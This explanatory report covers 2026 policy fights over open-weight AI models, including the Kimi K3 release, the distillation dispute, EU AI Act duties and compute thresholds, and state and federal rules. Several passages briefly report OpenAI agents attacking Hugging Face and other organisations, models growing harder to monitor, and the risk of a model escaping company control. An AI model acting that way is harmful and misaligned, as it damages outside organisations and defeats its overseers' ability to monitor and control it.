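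Democratic governance would require more, because the most important decisions about an internal-only model are whether to train it, what to let it do inside the company and when to shut it down. The public cannot influence those decisions unless someone outside the company knows that the model exists and what it did in tests. In November, much of what the public knew came from employees who spoke anonymously to a reporter. Some of them feared that their executives would choose profit over safety.

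## July to October 2026: the campaign against limits on open weights

Restricting a model to vetted users achieves less when someone else is giving away a similar one. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Mozilla later placed it two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index of general ability, at about 30% of the price. Fable was tested with its safeguards on, so the gap between the underlying models may have been larger. The launch still alarmed investors, and shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell.

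Some American officials wanted to keep such models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration considered four ways of doing so in 2025: putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; warning businesses against their models; making American hosts liable for security breaches; or using powers over supply chains. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four, but some of them had since left. After Kimi K3 appeared, senior officials discussed sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

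No ban could recall files that people had already downloaded, and an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. But few people own machines that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so the government could have cut off most American users by stopping cloud companies from hosting it.

### Two letters to Washington

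Start-ups objected first. On 22 July nearly 200 of them, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

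The figure of "hundreds" was the start-ups' own prediction, but they did depend on Chinese models. The maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, had acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a longer letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared data sets and testing tools. They did not mention China or Moonshot. Signing required very little of them, since none promised to publish a model.

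### Access, competition and control

The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. There is fairly good evidence that people do real work with open models and pay less for it. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of security tasks that two models always solved. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.AI, cost $6.12.

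OpenRouter's data probably overstates open models' share of total use, because the service suits developers who shop around. The price advantage can also disappear. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot launched the model in October at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Seven of the eight open models on OpenRouter's list were Chinese, which is awkward for a letter about American leadership.

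The signatories also said that open weights create rivalry among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and app makers, and that this keeps AI's gains "broadly shared". The best evidence of such rivalry would be companies with closed models cutting prices because of a strong open release. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% that July, but its costs had fallen and it also faced closed competitors, so it is unclear how much Kimi K3 contributed. Lower prices help buyers of AI but would not by themselves show that the gains are broadly shared, because anyone who runs a free model still has to pay for chips and servers, which several of the leading signatories sell.

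The case for customer control needs the least new evidence, since anyone who holds the weights can keep using them. Anthropic's customers had lost Fable 5 overnight in June, when the company switched it off in response to the government's export order. But holding the weights isn't enough to run a reliable service. In Mozilla's survey, developers put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blamed on a lack of good deployment tools.

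### Many eyes, including attackers'

The signatories made two claims about security. One was that outsiders can find and repair faults in a model if they have its weights. This is partly true, since AISI needs weights for some of its safety research. The signatories compared this with open-source software, where a volunteer's fix to a browser protects everyone who installs the update. But if a researcher trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can keep the old version or remove the new training. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

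They also claimed that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face provided a good example that month, when it used open-weight models to help fend off the OpenAI agents that attacked it (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). But attackers can use open-weight models too. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had the open model GLM-5.3 turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

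Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the alarm suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested it on the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By late summer, anyone with enough hardware could download and run the model.

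This evidence doesn't show that openness helps defenders overall. Openness helps most when defenders can act quickly on what they learn, but Firefox users have to wait for an update.

### The dispute over distillation

The letter's last argument was about distillation, a separate issue from publishing weights. Companies often use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the signatories asked policymakers to protect it. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying from closed models, and no broad limits on distillation itself.

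The White House had taken nearly the same position that week. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". He accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The dispute was therefore mostly about what Moonshot had done and how severely to punish it.

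There is better evidence that Moonshot used Claude than that Kimi K3 copied Fable. According to the trading platform Webull, Anthropic traced 3.4 million exchanges with its models, made through hundreds of fake accounts, to Moonshot earlier in the year. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total before Kimi K3 launched. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that several people he consulted did not see how Moonshot could have distilled it in time. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers late in training, or relied on older Claude models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

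A rough calculation shows why developers find distillation attractive. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens. At $25 per million, a typical price for a top model's output, they would cost $170,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing such a model. But 6.8 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the text typically used in the first phase of training a large model. Distillation on this scale could improve a capable model, but Moonshot would still have had to build that model first.

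Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, considers it nonsense to call distillation theft, because a model that learns from another model's answers is doing what AI companies did with everyone else's writing. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it used in training. The comparison makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it does not excuse opening fake accounts. Even Huang, who called distillation "fundamental to intelligence", said companies should face consequences for breaking contracts. Meta signed the letter defending distillation, although it had once banned the distillation of Llama 2.

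Enforcement may affect honest users too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's earlier turns, to make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Some researchers who edited conversations for legitimate experiments lost that option too.

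### Who signed, and what they sell

By 2 August, the list had grown from 25 names to 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text with the longer list. The table sorts the first 25 signatories and some later ones by their main business, although many are in more than one business.

| Main business | Among the first 25 | Examples of later signatories | What the business gains from open weights |
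|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | More customers who need machines to run models |
| Cloud and model hosting | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Models to host without paying to train them |
| Applications and services | Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Spotify, Uber, Zoom | Lower costs and a choice of suppliers |
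| Open models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | EleutherAI, Nous Research | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Closed frontier models | None | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Freedom to publish their smaller models, but more competition for the ones they sell |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst | Cheaper AI for the companies they fund |
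| Non-profit work and lobbying | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Open Compute Project Foundation | Support for their missions or members |

Nearly all the businesses on the first list would gain from cheap, plentiful models, because they sell complements such as chips, hosting and apps. Huang admits in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that "free AI should be great for chips". Nvidia also had reason to want more customers because OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend on it less. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main buyers.

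Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) said that none of the original signatories "sells access to a closed frontier model". This is true of models the signatories had developed themselves, and companies whose main business was selling such access were missing from the list. But some signatories did profit from closed models. Microsoft sold OpenAI's closed models through its cloud and was a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Perplexity and Replit built products on other companies' models, including closed ones. Meta is a borderline case because it launched its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, with closed weights 12 days after signing.

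Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 July, after their absence had attracted attention. Days earlier, an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared giving the government more say over which models companies could offer, since it had just delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI had also published gpt-oss a year earlier, so it had an interest in open models as well as closed ones. Its signature shows that opposing a ban could suit a seller of closed models, but OpenAI may still have been worried about Chinese competition.

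### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained on 27 July why his company had not signed. He said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He had two larger fears. The first was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The second was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would pursue the wrong goals.

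Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither fear. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army, and a ban on use by legitimate American businesses would be unlikely to stop criminals. He proposed three other measures.

1. Governments should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. He thinks China cannot make enough chips of its own to overtake the United States.
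2. They should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have.
3. They should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. China would have to take part, and he thought it might, because biological weapons threaten it too.

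Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while even a very fast vaccine programme takes years to protect people. He wanted tests to settle such questions case by case.

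Masnick replied that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good. This overstates Amodei's position, since neither chip controls nor action against distillation would stop an American developer from publishing its weights. But most of the best open models were Chinese, and both measures would delay those models and probably make them weaker. American start-ups would then lose some of the benefits of open models even if downloading them stayed legal.

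Whether the third measure would treat open and closed models evenly depends on how they are tested. When AISI and CAISI compared the American models with Kimi K3, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. On a test like that, the best closed models would look more dangerous than any open one. If a regulator tested each model as released, a closed model could pass because its developer monitors users and blocks requests, while an equally capable open model could fail because anyone can remove its safeguards. The second kind of test measures the risk to the public more accurately, but it would allow Anthropic to sell capabilities that its open competitors could not release.

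Anthropic's commercial interest is at least as clear as Nvidia's. It sold closed models, had never published an open-weight one, and was preparing to go public when a cheap rival nearly matched its best product. All three of its proposals could slow such rivals. According to the *New York Times* report, Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. That is compatible with Amodei's denial, because chip controls and penalties for distillation restrict competitors without banning open weights.

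Evidence also suggests that Amodei believed what he wrote. He had described the same two fears in an essay six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed, and Anthropic would have to submit its own models to the tests. OpenAI was less consistent. By October it had stopped pressing for chip controls on China, aides and lobbyists told Politico (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Anthropic's consistency makes its motives more believable, though a sincerely held position can also help a company's sales.

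### A statement from the laboratories' staff

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that AI had begun to speed up AI research while competition made it hard for any company to slow down. Willison notes that Anthropic's programming tool wrote about 80% of its code. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter on open weights.

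The two requests are compatible, because a government could leave published models alone and still prepare ways to limit the training of more powerful ones. But anyone with enough computing power could use a strong open model to automate research, so an agreement covering only a few American laboratories would not control the pace of research for long. The employees have relevant knowledge that the public lacks, but they are unelected, work for the companies concerned and often own shares in them.

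### Models that no company can switch off

Businesses made most of the case for open weights in July, but some human-rights campaigners want them for a different reason. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, November 2026) describes a dissident planning a protest. If she asks a hosted chatbot for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or dishonest employee might steal them. Nobody else receives her questions when she runs a model on her own laptop. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped activists use AI to build tools for organising protests and supporting prisoners' families.

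The privacy argument is strong, as long as the laptop itself is secure. Gladstein is less convincing when he says closed models usually require a bank card, since ChatGPT and Claude both have free plans. He also says nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from Hugging Face, but a government can block the website, as China has done. People can still share copies once someone has downloaded the model. Gladstein notes that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, so the main place to find open models now belongs to a company with a large stake in their use.

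Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Better models need more expensive machines, which many dissidents cannot afford. For now, open weights offer this protection mainly to people who have good equipment or a group that can provide it. An authoritarian government can download the same models and use them for surveillance, but it usually has the money and staff to obtain AI anyway, while dissidents have fewer alternatives.

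### What Washington did

On 4 August, American officials told AI companies at a closed White House meeting that open-weight models would be exempt from a new safety-testing scheme. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account, which called this a setback for Amodei. The scheme was voluntary even for closed models. It included a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

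By 15 October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or announced a general policy on it, according to Zhou. It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies could buy, and on encouraging American alternatives. In September, Lutnick played down the threat, describing China's open models as students of American ones (Axios, *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026).

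The *New York Times* attributed the retreat to pressure from Silicon Valley, and the timing supports that. But officials had rejected similar plans in 2025, before any of these letters. In June 2026 the administration had also declined to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due to visit in September, so officials might have waited anyway. The letters probably made a ban less likely, but nobody can tell how likely it would have been without them.

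### Meta returns to open weights

On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). At 4 bits per parameter, Glimmer's weights take up about 15 GB, so a good home computer can run it. By October, Meta had also published Muse Spark Open.

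In an essay of more than 6,000 words, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presented open American models as the way to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026)). He had been more cautious a year earlier. Meta's market position again helps explain the change, because its AI strategy was struggling, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The US government had also just decided not to restrict open weights.

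Zuckerberg also announced an independent board to help govern releases. The board could become a check on the company, but it would make governance more democratic only if the people affected had some say in its membership or decisions.

### How far behind are the open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he found the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a general index and compared their dates. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because more time had passed without a change to the model.

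Other methods give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret questions, which developers cannot train on in advance. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Source | What was compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro; about 6 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model |
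| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests; 8 to 10 on private ones |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because some developers prepare their models for questions they already know. All these measures also exclude closed companies' unreleased models. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had internal models far ahead of their public ones, so the gap between the best open models and the best models in existence was probably larger than any figure in the table.

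A model three months behind the best is nearly as useful for writing a business plan. But a gap of four to seven months is how long a hospital's security team has to repair its systems before attackers can download the abilities that vetted defenders have now.

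## 2023 to December 2026: legal duties that depend on how a model is released

European regulators can require less paperwork from a developer that publishes a model's weights than from one that sells hosted access to an identical model. In California and New York, the written rules are almost the same for both, and in December 2026 no American federal law required a safety test before either kind of release. Developers therefore have a reason to direct arguments about access at lawmakers as well as customers, and they have done so since the European Union began writing rules for general-purpose models.

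### Mistral and the European compromise

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The first version regulated particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and set no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for these models. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded about two months before the vote, published the weights of its first model that September and soon became the best-known opponent of the new duties.

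Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that Parliament's version would hold back European AI companies. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, without penalties at first. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others had made a narrower request in July for lighter duties on people who publish models openly, because volunteers and university groups could not meet requirements written for large companies.

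Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Developers of every general-purpose model would have legal duties, with fewer for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models would have more duties, however they released them. Less than three months later, Mistral launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a hosted service, did not offer it for download, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the start-up's talk of European independence had served a large American company.

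The rule Mistral had asked for would have exempted all models, so its new closed product would have benefited as much as its open ones. The launch does not prove bad faith, though, because Mistral had never promised to publish everything and it released more open weights that April.

### Duties an open-source model escapes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they are powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

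The table combines the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as of July 2026) with those for systemic risk. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains the rule about representatives.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
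| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is sensible because people who can download a model can examine it directly, so they depend less on the developer's documents. The weights reveal little about the training data, though, and the two duties concerning that data still apply.

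The exemption makes little difference to most developers, since a serious laboratory writes technical documentation anyway. The rule about representatives may matter more, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and those that qualify do not need anyone in the EU to answer a regulator's questions.

### How a developer loses the exemption

Article 53 requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In July 2025 the European Commission explained how it reads these conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out.

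A licence that allows only research or non-commercial work does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to seek separate permission. The restriction on large users appears to rule out Meta's Llama models, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, but not DeepSeek's R1. A developer may still require credit and, within reason, forbid uses that would endanger the public.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption. A company that gives a model to students but sells it to businesses cannot call it open-source under the Act. Nor can a company that requires a support contract before users can download the model. Demanding users' personal data in exchange for the model can also count as charging. But a company may sell optional services alongside a free copy, so DeepSeek can publish R1 and charge for its own API. This distinction seems fair, because nobody has to buy the service to use the model.

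A developer loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk, however permissive the licence is. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

The guidelines also make someone who further trains a published model responsible for it as a new general-purpose model, but only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A hospital that adapts Llama to its own records would use far less, so it can use open weights without taking on a developer's duties.

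A developer could avoid the duties by keeping its model out of Europe. If it clearly forbids any distribution or use there, and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. That company would have to document training it did not carry out. Meta's Llama 4 licence did not forbid all use in Europe, because it let Europeans use finished products, but it shows that a developer can respond to a legal duty by offering less access.

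### What 10^25 operations measures

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the computing used to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count, which are the ones the model uses for that token.

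Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year later, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold |
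|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek V3, the basis of R1 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |

The Act therefore presumes that Llama 3.1 poses a systemic risk but does not presume this of Kimi K2, although Kimi K2 was clearly better at programming. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about a thirteenth of the computing used for Llama 3.1. If Kimi K2 had used all its parameters for every token, the estimate would have been 9.3 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

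The threshold measures how much computing a developer used to train a model, which is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. Distillation adds to the problem because it lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing. A rule based on computing also favours the developers who train most efficiently. In 2025 these were often Chinese open-weight developers, who had limited access to the best chips and good reason to use less computing.

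The formula covers only the main phase of training, whereas the Act also counts later work that improves a model. To push Kimi K2 over the threshold, Moonshot would have needed to use more than twice as much computing on that later work as on the main phase. That was unlikely in 2025, but developers have since put far more computing into later training, so estimates based only on parameters and tokens will increasingly undercount the total.

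Lawmakers still had reasons to base the threshold on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can notify the regulator early, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Capability tests also give conflicting results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The threshold is a reasonable first filter, provided that the Commission uses its power to designate efficient models that fall below it.

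Outsiders can do this arithmetic for the three models in the table because Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot published the figures. Developers of leading closed models usually do not publish theirs, so regulators depend on what those companies declare. In November 2026, three research and advocacy groups raised this problem in an open letter and urged the EU to build its own capacity to check declarations about computing and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

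### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, including all three in the table, into compliance.

Many companies followed a voluntary code of practice in the meantime. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta was still bound by the law and would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

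Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI's reported revenue is about $50 billion a year, so 3% would be about $1.5 billion.

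The EU amended the Act that summer, but the official text shows no change to the duties in Article 53 or to the open-source exemption. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the amendment mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

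The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

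OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before the new powers began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post, 高 reports. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

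A recall is the regulator's strongest power, but it would be much less effective against open models than hosted ones. OpenAI could remove a hosted model from Europe in an afternoon, as Anthropic had done worldwide in June, but it could not recall the copies of gpt-oss that Europeans had already downloaded.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company has not released. In October the Commission said it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Most of the Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face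 was still in testing. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, a company could have fewer duties under it for a dangerous model it keeps in-house than for a safer one it sells.

Uuk reports that the Commission was still asking questions in late November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

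### California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, failed partly because of a dispute over open release. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and made them liable for some of the harm those models caused. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li argued that this would discourage open release, because no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's sponsor narrowed the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because, he said, it regulated models by size instead of by how risky their uses were.

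SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have forbidden a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's approach, and the amended version has no such ban.

| Question | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
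|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Mainly developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
| What must large developers publish? | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Similar documents |
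| How soon must they report a serious incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Are open-weight models exempt? | No | No |
| Does internal use count? | Yes: large developers must assess its risks and send summaries to the state | Yes: the safety framework must cover it |
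| Can the state block a release? | No | No |

In both states, publishing weights counts as releasing the model, just as selling API access does, so a covered developer must produce the same report either way. The incident rule will work less well for open weights, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may learn of an attack from the news.

The state laws are likely to cover few open models, because their computing threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 used about 38% of that amount and Kimi K2 about 3%. The laws do not exempt open models, so one trained with enough computing could be covered.

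SB 53 covers internal-only models more fully than the EU Act does. A large developer must assess whether its own use of a model could cause a catastrophe, for example if the model escaped the company's control. But California receives summaries of these assessments in confidence, so the public would not have learned from them what Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees told Axios in November.

Because of the $500 million revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products could train a model above the threshold and still avoid most of the duties. The test, which lawmakers added to protect small companies, makes more sense for a company that wants customers than for a laboratory that does not plan to have any.

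### Who could stop a release in Washington

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the administration gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters listed the companies that had agreed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

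Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor that found a model dangerous would have no legal power to stop its release. The administration had other means, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Hashim and colleagues describe its approach by December as de facto approval before release.

By then, members of Congress had proposed three bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. The proposals differ most in who has to prove what.

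| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could block a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nobody, under the Accord itself | None set |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Revised by one of its sponsors | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the Secretary must defend if the developer asks for a hearing |
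| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Every advanced model needs approval first, so the developer has to make its case |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model fails government safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; under revision | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | Evidence that persuades the court, which need not defer to the department or to evaluators |

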